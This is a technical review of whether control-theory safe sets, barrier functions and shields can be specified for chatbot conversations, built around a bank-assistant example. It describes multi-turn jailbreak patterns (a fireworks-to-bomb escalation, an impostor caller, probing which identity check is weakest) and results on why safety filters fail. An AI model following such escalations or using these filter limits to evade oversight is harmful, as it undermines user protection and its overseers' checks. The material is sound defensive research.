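# Safe sets for conversations: can dialogue states be specified in advance, as safety filters and shields require?

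## Safe sets in control theory, and what changes when the system is a conversation

A safety filter is software that checks each command of an automated system before it takes effect and replaces any that would lead to an accident. Control engineers developed these filters for machines like cars, drones and walking robots. A filter works from a *safe set*, which is a collection of situations, specified beforehand, from which the machine can still avoid the accident for as long as it runs. In the past few years, researchers have begun to build similar filters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. Most existing safeguards judge one message at a time, but these researchers hope to keep a whole conversation inside a safe set. A car's situation is easy to describe, but whether the approach can work for conversations depends largely on how one describes the situation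 a conversation is in.

### A car and a wall

A car driving straight at a wall can be described by two numbers, its distance d from the wall and its speed v. Control theorists call these numbers the car's *state* because they are enough to predict what the car will do next, given its commands. The *failure set* contains the states that count as harm already done, which here are all the states in which the car has hit the wall.

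The safe set is smaller than the set of all states outside the failure set, because the car needs room to stop. With a maximum deceleration a, a car moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/2a. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a deceleration of 6 m/s², that is 900/12 = 75 metres. A car doing 30 m/s at 60 metres from the wall has not hit anything yet, but even under full braking it will hit the wall at about 13 m/s. The safe set therefore contains only the states in which the distance d to the wall is at least v²/2a.

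Nobody can check a system's safety at infinitely many future moments one by one. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), explains how *invariance* makes this unnecessary. A set of states is invariant if, whenever the system starts inside it, some way of choosing commands keeps it there forever. A safe set is an invariant set that contains no failure states. Many sets meet this definition. A robot that never moves stays in one but does nothing useful, and a chatbot that declines every request would be in much the same position. Designers therefore look for the largest safe set they can find, because it leaves the machine the most freedom.

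The filter has three parts. The *fallback* is an emergency behaviour, here full braking. The *monitor* predicts whether the fallback would still succeed after the proposed command. A *switching rule* lets the command through if so and applies the fallback otherwise. Suppose the filter acts once a second and the driver wants to hold 30 m/s. At 110 metres, the monitor finds that one more second leaves 80 metres, which is enough to stop, so the filter allows the command. At 100 metres, the same command would leave 70 metres, five too few, so the filter brakes. Hsu and colleagues prove that a system with such a filter never fails, regardless of who or what is driving, provided that it starts in a state the monitor accepts and that the monitor's predictions are right. This holds even if the fallback is weak, but a weak fallback shrinks the safe set and makes the filter intervene more often.

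### Two functions that mark the safe set

For the car, a formula gives the safe set directly. Most systems have no such formula, and the usual substitute is the *safety value function*. Let g(x) measure how far state x is from failure; for the car, this is d. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will have if it starts at x and is controlled as safely as possible. For the car, V = d − v²/2a. At 30 m/s, the value is 25 metres when the car is 100 metres away, and −15 metres when it is 60 metres away, which means it needs 15 more metres to stop in time. The largest safe set consists of exactly the states where V is zero or more.

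To compute V without a formula, one solves an equation that ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it, known as a Bellman equation (or, when an opponent is involved, an Isaacs equation):

V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

Here u is the command, w stands for whatever the designer cannot control, such as gusts of wind or other drivers, and f is the rule that yields the next state. The inner minimum finds the worst w for each command, and the maximum then selects the u with the best worst case. V is the smaller of the current margin and the worst margin still to come. In the car example, one second of full braking from 100 metres leaves 73 metres at 24 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 48 metres, so the value is again 25. One second of coasting leaves 70 metres at 30 m/s, with a value of −5. Braking gives the maximum, so V stays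 at 25.

The exact calculation works backwards in time over a grid of states, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hsu and colleagues say it stops being practical beyond about six continuous variables. With a hundred grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 cells for two variables and 10¹² for six.

Switching at the edge of the safe set also makes for late, jerky interventions. A *barrier function* h gives a smoother filter. Its sign marks a safe set (h is zero or more inside), and in every state of that set some available command must satisfy

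dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall fast. At the edge it may not fall at all. The filter then picks, among the commands that meet the condition, the one closest to what the driver asked for.

With h = d − v²/2a and α(h) = 0.6h, the filter does not intervene on a car travelling at 30 m/s until it is 125 metres from the wall. If the car is still at that speed at 100 metres, the filter requires half the maximum braking force, and at 75 metres it requires all of it. Any h that meets the condition works, even if the safe set it defines is smaller than the largest possible one. Finding such an h is the hard part, since there is no general recipe for complicated systems and learned candidates need a separate check.

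### Shields

A second tradition comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) wanted to let a program learn by trial and error without ever breaking a safety rule. Their *shield* is a safety filter computed from a finite model and a rule written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events, with operators for "always", "at the next step" and "until".

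Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear on the valve. The designers write a coarse model of the tank with finitely many states, called the *abstraction*, which describes how the level can change from one second to the next. The model can be imprecise, as the flow ranges are, but it must include everything the real tank can do.

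The rule and the abstraction together define a game between two players. One represents the environment and chooses what the water does; the other represents the controller and chooses the valve setting. The tank's game has 602 states. To solve it, a program starts with all the states that break no rule. It deletes every state in which the environment has a move that would take the game outside the remaining set however the controller responds, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states, called the *winning region*, are the safe set.

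All of this happens before the controller is switched on. At run time the shield only looks up which actions keep the system inside the region. For the tank, it forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and up to six litres may flow in during that time, so a tank that starts at 94 could reach the forbidden 100. A shield can either give the controller a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or check its choice afterwards and correct it if necessary.

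The guarantee covers only environments that fit the abstraction. If the real tank does something the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won and the guarantee no longer applies. Almost a decade later, building the model still takes most of the work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that automates nearly everything else. The library's shields use probabilities, so a user can, for example, request a shield that blocks any action with more than a 5 per cent risk of an unsafe state within fifteen steps. But the user still has to supply the model, the rule, and a *translation function* that turns each raw observation into a state of the model.

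### What the methods take for granted

All of this assumes that someone or something can observe the state, that there is a model of how the state changes, and that people have agreed on the failure set.

The theory allows for imperfect sensors and inexact models. A filter with poor sensors can work on an *information state*, which is all the information it has gathered so far, and treat that state as dangerous unless it rules out failure. An inexact model can include a range of disturbances. But the survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter still needs in practice, including up-to-date estimates of the state with justified error bounds, and corrective actions that the machine can carry out.

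The third presupposition cannot be relaxed, because every definition above begins with a failure set that somebody has written down. The mathematics cannot show whether that set is the right one. This rarely causes trouble for cars. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) note in *BarrierSteer* that most barrier-function methods assume a constraint known in advance, and that this assumption is often unrealistic for language models.

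The problem of specifying dialogue states does not arise when the filter protects a machine rather than the conversation itself. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model sets goals for a machine, a conventional controller operates it, and a filter checks the result. The machine's state still consists of positions and speeds.

### The state of a conversation

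In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) compare a car approaching stopped traffic with a chatbot helping a child prepare food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave. Specifying a microwave-safe bowl at the outset corresponds to braking early.

They use this analogy to carry over the failure set, largest safe set, value function and three-part filter. The human takes the place of w, the part the designer cannot control. A state is safe if the AI has a way of behaving that avoids failure against every human behaviour the designer considers conceivable. The designer chooses what counts as conceivable, and if that includes everything a person could type, the filter will be very cautious.

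The position paper *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) applies the same ideas to existing moderation classifiers. These classifiers roughly approximate a safe set by sorting outputs into allowed and disallowed, but they cannot ensure invariance from one turn to the next.

The state of a conversation can always be defined as its *history*, which is everything the user, model and tools have said and done so far. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes language models this way. The state is the sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) up to now, each step appends one more, and the state space is the set of all possible token sequences. This fully describes the text the model has to work with.

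It is also useless for computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a short conversation of a thousand tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible histories. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten continuations made sense at each point, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would remain, far more than the 10¹² cells that are already hard for the exact method to handle in physical systems. For practical purposes no history ever recurs, so a table of safe histories would never contain the current one. Records of how earlier conversations ended can't be used to judge the current one until somebody decides which of them resemble it.

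So every workable method needs a *state abstraction*, a rule that maps each history to a smaller description on which to judge safety. It plays the part of Pranger and Könighofer's translation function, except that a thermometer or a gauge no longer supplies most of the answer. (It must not lump together histories that call for different treatment, a condition that has exact forms.)

Researchers have tried very different abstractions. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, turn each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They also train a neural network to carry a running summary from turn to turn, because the latest message alone does not determine what comes next. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) instead uses the model's *internal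 activations* at the latest token, which are the numbers in one of its layers. The exact state would include the model's stored record of everything it has read, but that record grows with every token, so the method leaves it out. The method also assumes that the model always picks the most likely next token, which removes chance from the dynamics.

### Who is driving?

The control input in the car is clearly the pedals, or more exactly the forces they produce, but published work on conversations defines the control input in at least three incompatible ways.

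In Hu and colleagues' formulation, the embedding of the user's message "serves as the control input" and the model's reply is the observed output. Their filter stops messages before they reach the model. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, instead treat the model's reply as the control input. The reply can be any sequence of tokens up to a fixed length, and the equation for V has the same form, with an encoding of the history in place of x. Bajcsy and Fisac likewise treat the AI's next word or sentence as the control and the user as the possible adversary. For Tran and colleagues, the control is a change to the model's internal activations while it generates its reply, and *Preemptive Detection and Steering* also intervenes there.

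*SafeCtrl-RL* (2026) adjusts the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and regenerates the reply until it scores well enough. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes one method that intervenes in the choice of the next token and another that adds one steerable token to the front of every prompt.

The choice of what counts as the control changes which states are safe. Hu and colleagues give the example of a user who claims to work for a fireworks company and asks how production works, then how fireworks differ from a bomb, and then for the production process of each. The reply about the difference is harmless in itself, but they place it outside the invariant set because a next question exists that will draw a harmful answer from the model. This classification is right if the model is a fixed mechanism, but if the model's reply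 is the control, the same state is inside the safe set, because the assistant can still decline the next question.

Tran and colleagues use simplified dynamics in which the rate of change of the activations equals the control, so the filter can push the state in any direction. Under that assumption, the system rarely reaches a state that is still safe but from which failure is unavoidable, and the filter's success depends almost entirely on whether the learned boundary is in the right place.

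The point about declining raises a doubt about the whole analogy. A car needs 75 metres to stop, whereas a chatbot can refuse within one turn. If refusal is always possible and never does harm, every state short of failure is safe, and the filter can check each reply as it comes instead of looking ahead. Pandya and colleagues dispute that refusal never does harm, because an assistant that is steering a car towards an obstacle can cause the crash by refusing to act. The child with the metal bowl is a different problem, since the advice has already been sent and the child may no longer be reading. Looking ahead therefore matters most where consequences continue after the message, or where refusing can itself do harm. It may add little in a conversation that only has to avoid printing a forbidden text.

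### A bank assistant with two rules

We can compare the different abstractions with one example. A bank uses a language model on its support line and gives it access to customer records and the ability to make transfers. The model must follow two rules. Rule A forbids it from revealing account details before verifying the caller's identity. Rule B forbids it from helping an impostor.

The conversation has six turns. In turn 1 a caller gives the name Maria Keller and asks for her account balance. In turn 2 the assistant asks for her date of birth and a code the bank has just sent to her phone. In turn 3 the caller supplies both, and the bank's system confirms them. In turn 4 the assistant reads out the balance. In turn 5 the caller asks to move the money to another account, and adds that it has to be done before Maria comes home from hospital and wants her phone back. In turn 6 the assistant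 either makes the transfer or declines.

Rule A concerns order, and the methods of Alshiekh and colleagues fit it well. In temporal logic it can be written roughly as "no disclosure until verification". The abstraction only needs to track whether verification has taken place, and the shield blocks disclosures until it has. The resulting game is tiny compared with the water tank's, although something still has to recognise a disclosure when the assistant words it unusually. The conversation above obeys Rule A throughout, even if the assistant makes the transfer.

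Rule B concerns meaning. Rule A tracks whether the caller has passed verification, and that has not changed between turn 3 and turn 5. By turn 5, though, a passing remark about a hospital and a phone has given the caller away, and nobody could list in advance all the remarks that would do so.

Rule B is also ambiguous about what counts as a failure. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish failures in the world, which may include facts about the person that the AI cannot see, from the *inferred* failure set, the states in which the AI's own information indicates that something may have gone wrong. Rule B failed in the world at turn 4, when the impostor already had Maria's balance. But the first three turns would have been identical if the real Maria had been typing, so no filter that works from the history could have told the two apart. Only a stricter identity check could have helped. A filter can enforce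 only a narrower version of Rule B, in which the assistant must stop helping once the conversation shows that the caller isn't Maria. Turn 4 doesn't break this version of the rule, but a transfer in turn 6 would.

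## Theory: what a safe set of conversations must satisfy, and what has been proved

### When two histories can share a state

A state abstraction discards most of a conversation, and a safe set computed on the remainder is only useful if the remainder still contains everything that matters to safety. Suppose an abstraction gives two histories the same state. They must then agree in two respects:

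- *Status*: either both histories are in the failure set or neither is.
- *Transitions*: for every action the assistant can take, both lead to the same next states with the same probabilities.

Computer scientists call an abstraction with these properties a *bisimulation*. The properties suffice for the deletion procedure that yields a shield's safe set. If the status condition holds, the procedure starts with the right histories. If the transition condition holds too, it deletes an abstract state only when it would have deleted every history in that state. The result is the safe set of histories, written more briefly. (A filter that guards only against the worst case can manage with less. The possible next states have to match, but their probabilities don't.)

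A working filter also needs to be able to compute the state from the conversation so far.

The bank assistant example shows how each condition can fail. Suppose the abstraction keeps only the latest message, and two callers ask for a balance, but only the first has passed verification. If the assistant tells both callers "Your balance is 2,310 euros", this violates the status condition, because the two histories share a state although only the second breaks Rule A.

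Now suppose the abstraction records only whether the assistant has broken a rule so far. Before answering, the assistant has broken no rule with either caller, so the two histories share a state and have the same status. But reading out the balance is harmless in the first conversation and a failure in the second, which violates the transition condition. Adding one bit that records whether verification has succeeded fixes both abstractions for Rule A.

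Rule B would ideally use a bit for whether the caller is really Maria, but the conversation so far may not reveal this. Labeling every turn of a past conversation "unsafe" because the conversation ended badly breaks the same requirement, though less obviously. That label depends on turns that hadn't happened yet, so a classifier trained on it can at best estimate the probability of a bad ending.

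Filters that score each exchange separately use the latest-message abstraction. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes the resulting failures, in which every exchange scores below the threshold but the session as a whole becomes unsafe.

No practical abstraction of open conversation is likely to meet the transition condition exactly, and small errors add up. If the predicted probabilities of the next states are off by at most 1 percentage point per turn, the predicted chance of reaching a failure within 20 turns can be off by as much as 20 points. Guarantees for single turns also weaken over longer conversations. If an assistant is safe with probability at least 0.99 on each turn, whatever happened before, its guaranteed probability of staying safe is only 0.82 over 20 turns and 0.37 over 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds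 and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by dividing the space of embeddings into regions, called modes, and bounding the risk within a mode separately from the risk of moving between modes. In experiments on six language models, measured safety exceeded the certified bounds, as it should if the bounds are valid.

### If the assistant can always refuse

A chatbot may not need anything like a braking distance. Suppose that in every state outside the failure set, the filter can make the assistant refuse, and that after a refusal the conversation is still outside the failure set, whatever the user does next. Then the set of all states outside the failure set is invariant, because refusing always keeps the conversation inside it. It is also the largest safe set, because a safe set contains no failure states.

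In the equation for the safety value function, refusing then always has a worst-case value of zero or more, so V is zero or more exactly where the current margin g is. The filter only has to refuse when a reply would itself be a failure. Predicting later turns makes the conversation no safer, just as a car that could stop instantly at any speed would not need to brake early.

The filter may still need memory, as the shield for Rule A does. But the procedure that computes that shield deletes no states, because the assistant can withhold the balance indefinitely. In the water tank, by contrast, opening the valve commits the controller for three seconds. The accumulating risks in *Stateful Guardrails* also require memory, because the filter has to look back at earlier replies to determine what a new one adds, which is a different task from looking ahead.

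Looking ahead is necessary when refusal can do harm, as with Pandya and colleagues' driving assistant, or an agent that is moving a company's files and stops after deleting the originals but before writing the copies. The designer may also count some refusals as failures. For example, suppose a bank customer is stranded abroad with a dying phone and asks the assistant to unblock her card. If the assistant hasn't verified her identity by the time the battery is nearly flat, unblocking the card may help a thief, and refusing may leave a real customer stranded. The state is then already outside the safe set, even though nothing bad has happened yet. To stay inside it, the assistant needed to verify her earlier in the call.

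It also becomes necessary when the filter cannot force a refusal, as with the advice already sent about the metal bowl. An agent may have handed a task to another agent that the filter doesn't control. A filter that only adjusts the model's instructions or activations may make a refusal more likely but not guaranteed.

Looking ahead also helps if the filter sometimes misses failures, which the derivation assumes it never does. Suppose it misses 2 per cent of harmful replies, independently of one another. A user who gets the model to attempt 50 harmful replies will see at least one with probability 0.64, compared with 0.10 for five attempts. Steering the conversation elsewhere early reduces the number of attempts. This may be the best argument for Hu and colleagues' barrier filter, which can block any message and so could in principle wait for the dangerous one. But the benefit depends on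 measured error rates, and invariance alone doesn't establish it.

### A barrier function from almost any classifier

The broadest theorem in this area comes from *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025). Under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier defines a barrier function for almost every choice of a language model's weights. *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, a survey the three wrote with a fourth author, restates the theorem in a single sentence.

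A language model represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention shifts each vector in response to others, and the final position of the last vector determines the next token. Silvestre and colleagues treat the layers as moments in continuous time, so that the vectors glide over the surface of an ellipsoid. They then put an extra token at the front of the prompt and let a controller push its vector in any direction, with any force. A classifier h₀ scores how toxic the text would be with the predicted token added. With a toxicity threshold γ, the candidate barrier function is

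h = γ − h₀(last vector)

The controller acts on the first vector, whereas h depends on the last. A push therefore can't change h immediately, but it can change how fast h is rising or falling. A car's pedals work the same way, since they act on the speed at once and on the distance to the wall only later. The theorem therefore uses a *second-order* barrier function. It applies the barrier condition to

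h₁ = dh/dt + α(h)

If both h and h₁ start at zero or more and the controller keeps h₁ there, h cannot become negative.

For this to work, the controller needs some push that raises h₁ whenever h₁ would otherwise fall too fast. There may be no such push if the classifier is flat, so that small movements of the last vector leave the score unchanged. Silvestre and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen at or beyond the edge of the safe set. Attention may also fail to transmit the push in the required direction, but they prove that this can happen only on a set of weights of measure zero. Transmission can fail only if a certain determinant is zero. The determinant is an analytic function of the weights, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, and one explicit choice of weights makes it non-zero.

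Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, point out that the argument for "almost every" choice of weights holds for one fixed state at a time, and that different states can have different exceptional weights. A model's weights can therefore be exceptional for some state even if the probability of this is zero for any given state. Anyone relying on the theorem for a particular trained model has to check the condition across all the states the model may pass through.

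A bigger limitation for conversations is that time in the theorem runs from the model's first layer to its last while it produces a single token. The model then appends that token and begins again from a new starting state, with a new function h because the classifier scores the whole text so far. The theorem guarantees that the score stays below γ during a pass that starts inside the safe set, but not that the next pass will start there. Invariance is unproved both from token to token and from turn to turn. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats the sequence of tokens as the trajectory and intervenes on the predicted tokens.

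The proof also doesn't depend on h₀ measuring toxicity, and would work equally well with a smooth score for politeness or literary style. Silvestre and colleagues prove that a controller can keep a score below a threshold in their model of a transformer, but they don't design the controller or run any experiments.

Singh and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, strengthen the result. Under the original theorem, h may hover just above zero, where a tiny error is enough to push it over. They add a penalty, a *barrier Lyapunov function*, that grows without limit as h falls towards a chosen margin ε. One version is

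log(h / (h − ε))

Their filter restricts how this penalty can change and pulls h back up towards a target level when h has dropped below that level. They prove that h never falls below its starting value or the target level, whichever is lower. With their settings (γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and a target of 0.3), a text that starts with a toxicity score of 0.2 or less should never rise above 0.2.

The premises are strict. The classifier must be smooth, the controller must update continuously and be able to make corrections as large as needed, and the starting state must not be approaching the margin too fast. The guarantee also holds only while the state stays in a certified region, which excludes every state where the classifier is flat. The excluded states include the least toxic ones, because a smooth score is flat at its minimum.

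Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a very small transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. The toxicity score depends only on the angle between the second token and a fixed "safe" direction. In 150 runs, the median closest approach to the toxicity boundary was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for a filter built on the original theorem. No run crossed the boundary, but two (1.3 per cent) breached the margin that the theorem protects. They think the likely cause is that a computer updates the control in steps, while the proof assumes continuous updates. The extra clearance required about 56 times as much control effort. When they added an adversarial disturbance of size 0.1 to the control, 18 per cent of runs crossed the boundary, compared with 55 per cent for the older filter. At twice that size, the figures were 65 and 78 per cent. They make no claim about deployed language models.

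One of their side results shows what a guarantee about the text itself would require. Many classifiers aren't smooth, so the filter may have to use a smooth substitute. If the substitute never differs from the real classifier by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the substitute leaves a margin of at least 0.07 on the classifier. The same subtraction would extend the guarantee to human judgement if someone could bound the disagreement between the classifier and human judgement on every possible text. Singh and colleagues don't attempt this, and a single vile sentence with a low score would break the guarantee. Tran and colleagues' guarantee for internal activations has the same gap, since it holds only if their learned barriers capture the intended property.

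### A budget for unsafe text

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, treat each generated token as one time step. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. A separate cost model gives each new token a safety cost of zero or more, and the total for a response must stay within a budget.

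They add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the full amount d, and after a token with cost c it becomes

z′ = (z − c) / γ

Here γ is a discount factor, unrelated to the toxicity threshold above. With a budget of 10 and no discounting (γ = 1), costs of 4 and 3 leave 3, so a continuation that costs 5 would exceed the budget. The full text already determines z, but making z explicit turns a constraint on the whole response into a condition on the current state.

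The proof then assigns an infinite cost to every state in which the budget has run out. Any method of choosing tokens that has a positive probability of exceeding the budget therefore has an infinite expected cost, so an optimal method with a finite expected cost must stay within the budget *almost surely* (with probability one). The theorem assumes that such a method exists, which requires some way of finishing the response within the budget. A brief refusal is usually one, so the assumption closely resembles the premise that refusing is always possible and harmless. If the cost model assigned a high enough cost to every reply, including refusals, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

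Ji and colleagues replace the text with the language model's internal state for speed. Their proof still holds if this replacement preserves both the costs and the transitions, which is close to the definition of a bisimulation. They assume that a suitable mapping from text to internal state exists, but don't verify it for a particular network. The assumption is plausible in their case because the internal state they use stores entries for every token so far, so it discards very little but grows with the text. A compact summary of a long conversation would need a separate argument.

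InferenceGuard approximates the theory. It uses a large number in place of infinity, trains a small network to predict whether a response will stay within budget, and searches a limited number of possible continuations. On test prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, it kept 91.04 per cent of responses within budget for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100 per cent for Beaver-7B-v3, which has had some. The Alpaca-7B result falls short of the theorem's probability one because the theorem describes an optimal method, which a limited search doesn't always find.

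The cost model also determines what counts as within budget, so if it assigns no cost to a harmful paragraph, a response containing that paragraph can still satisfy the theorem. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attacks to future work. Their budget covers one response to one prompt, although a designer could carry any unused budget over from turn to turn.

### What no filter can do

If refusal is always available and harmless, the hard part is recognising a failure. Two papers prove that no filter can do this in every case.

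*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem: if some programs have a certain behavior, such as deleting the user's files, and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behavior. Language models write programs, so no filter can correctly judge every program a model might write for such behavior.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to texts of limited length. They therefore give a second argument that covers such texts. What a text conveys depends partly on what its reader knows. If the model will express its answer in any form the user requests, and the filter has to account for anything the user might know, then any text could be conveying forbidden content, so the filter must permit everything or nothing.

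These results rule out a filter that is always right, but not one that refuses every program it can't prove harmless. The practical question is how many harmless programs such a filter would also refuse. Control engineers make the same trade-off when they accept a barrier function whose safe set is smaller than the largest possible one. Glukhov and colleagues fairly cite virus detection as a sign of how hard the problem remains in practice, but virus scanners are still worth running.

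They also discuss the alternative of restricting the model to a pre-approved set of outputs. This prevents unexpected text but makes the model considerably less useful. A bank might accept that limitation for part of its service. If the assistant can only choose among prepared sentences, and ordinary software fills in the account details, the possible outputs are few enough for a shield to handle.

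Glukhov and colleagues also argue that harm can be spread over several conversations, none of which is objectionable alone. A safe set defined over single conversations cannot exclude such harm, however good the abstraction. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, which in effect makes the user's whole record the state.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish all harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, that some puzzles take a guaranteed minimum amount of time to solve. They also prove that for some models and definitions of harm, no efficient output filter can distinguish harmful outputs from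 safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

The premise that the filter is weaker than the model is realistic, because operators want filters that need little compute. But the theorems establish only that unfilterable models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct for the prompt theorem may behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The theorems and this precedent are good reasons not to promise that a filter will work for every model, but they are little help in estimating how often a given filter will fail on the model it guards.

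The prompt theorem also requires a large variety of innocent prompts, so it doesn't apply to a service where customers choose from a short menu. The output theorem matters only where harm is difficult to recognise. The paper's example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. The harm in reading out an account balance to an unverified caller is much easier to recognise.

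Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. This follows from their theorems if it is read as a claim about guarantees that hold for every model. The conclusion gives some support to methods that examine a model's internal activations, although access to activations doesn't by itself provide a way to interpret them.

### Bounding a failure rate instead

One can also estimate how often conversations go wrong, without specifying a safe set. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for doing this. The user describes a distribution of conversations, and the program draws independent samples from it, runs the language model on each and has a judge decide whether the result was acceptable. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives a confidence interval for the true failure rate.

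For conversations, they encode an earlier method that starts from a network of questions designed to elicit harmful answers, with links between questions of similar meaning. The program picks a question at random, moves to a linked one and then to a third, and puts each to the model along with the conversation so far. The conversation passes only if the judge finds all three replies safe. In a variant, the program moves to a question closer to the harmful goal if the model complied with the last one, and to one further away if it refused.

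This approach avoids most of the difficulties above. Because the real model produces every reply, there is no need for an abstraction that predicts what comes next or a proof that a set is invariant. If 200 sampled conversations contain no failures, the upper limit of the 95 per cent interval for the true failure rate is 1.8 per cent. With 1,000 sampled conversations and no failures, it is 0.37 per cent.

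But the result only measures how often conversations fail and doesn't prevent any failures. A rate of 0.37 per cent allows 3,700 failures in a million conversations. The figure also applies only to the distribution the user described, whereas an attacker can search for a rare path that leads to failure and use it repeatedly. A safe set, if one could be specified correctly, would protect against that path too.

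The choice of distribution can greatly change the result. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that calculates guaranteed bounds for each prompt, then samples prompts to draw conclusions about a whole distribution. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of the adversarial contexts in its privacy test were risky for each of five models. In its toxicity test, the guaranteed minimum was 14 per cent for one of those models, Qwen3-4B, and between 83 and 90 per cent for three others. Chaudhary and colleagues combined this verifier with Lumos and found that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under their own adversarial prompts.

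These figures, like the theorems about toxicity scores, depend on the judge that decides whether a reply is unsafe. Chaudhary and colleagues have the user supply the judge, which is not part of their language, and note that the results are sensitive to its accuracy. If a judge catches only four in five of the conversations that fail, two hundred conversations without a recorded failure limit the true failure rate to about 2.3 per cent instead of 1.8. This correction is possible only if someone has checked the judge against a more reliable standard.

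## Human and machine ratings: where the label "unsafe" comes from

Ratings from a group of people who have read the same conversations are usually the more reliable standard for what counts as unsafe. Every learned safe set depends on these ratings or on a model's imitation of them, because a classifier can only learn a boundary from examples that are already labeled.

### Four ways to label a conversation

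Hu and colleagues use a judge model to give each turn a score, such as 1 (safe) or 5 (unsafe). In their example, questions about heist films score 1, and a request to turn the plots into a plan for a real heist scores 5. Replies whose scores count as safe make up what they call the "user-specified safety region", so in practice the judge model determines which replies are in it.

Tran and colleagues take a yes-or-no label for a whole reply from human raters or an automated classifier, then copy it to the internal activations at every token of the reply. If one 20-token sentence makes a 200-token reply unsafe, the other 180 tokens are also labeled unsafe in the training data.

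*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labels conversations by the assistant's replies. It contains 4,053 conversations in Chinese and English, in which human writers try to lead a chatbot into unsafe replies over 3 to 10 turns. Judge models score each of the tested model's replies from 1 to 10. The lowest of these is the conversation's score, and a score below 7 counts as a successful attack.

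SafeMTData, another collection of conversations, labels each conversation by what the user does. A conversation is positive if it records an attack by ActorAttack, an automated method that works towards a forbidden goal over several turns, even if the assistant refuses at the end. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule-based monitor on both collections without pooling their labels.

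An invented conversation with a bank's assistant shows how much these schemes can differ. In turn 1, a caller asks what the bank checks when someone forgets a password, and the assistant repeats what the bank's website says. In turn 2, the caller asks which check is easiest to get past. The assistant gives a paragraph of advice on avoiding fraud, but mentions in one sentence that staff rarely ask for more proof from callers who know their recent transactions. In turn 3, the caller asks for a script for posing as a customer, and the assistant refuses. Suppose the judge model gives the three turns scores of 1, 3 and 1, and human raters find that the sentence in turn 2 breaks the bank's policy.

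| Labelling scheme | The conversation as it happened | If the assistant had also refused in turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score for each turn | Turn 2 is safe or unsafe, depending on the cut-off; the other turns are safe | Every turn is safe |
| One label per reply, copied to every token | All of reply 2 is unsafe, including the advice on fraud; the other replies are safe | Every token is safe |
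| Violation by the assistant | The whole conversation is unsafe | The whole conversation is safe |
| Attack by the user | The whole conversation is unsafe | The whole conversation is unsafe |

The right-hand column matters most for a safe set. In these cases nobody has been harmed and the assistant has done what its designers wanted, but the attack label is still positive. Such labels are useful for finding attackers, but a filter trained to treat them as failures would place a successful refusal outside the safe set.

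Copying a reply's label back to its start has the same flaw as labelling every turn of a conversation by how it ended, because the label depends on words the model hasn't chosen yet. Suppose 100 replies to the same question share their first ten words, and 30 turn out to be harmful while the other 70 are harmless. After those ten words, the best a classifier can do is predict a 30 per cent risk.

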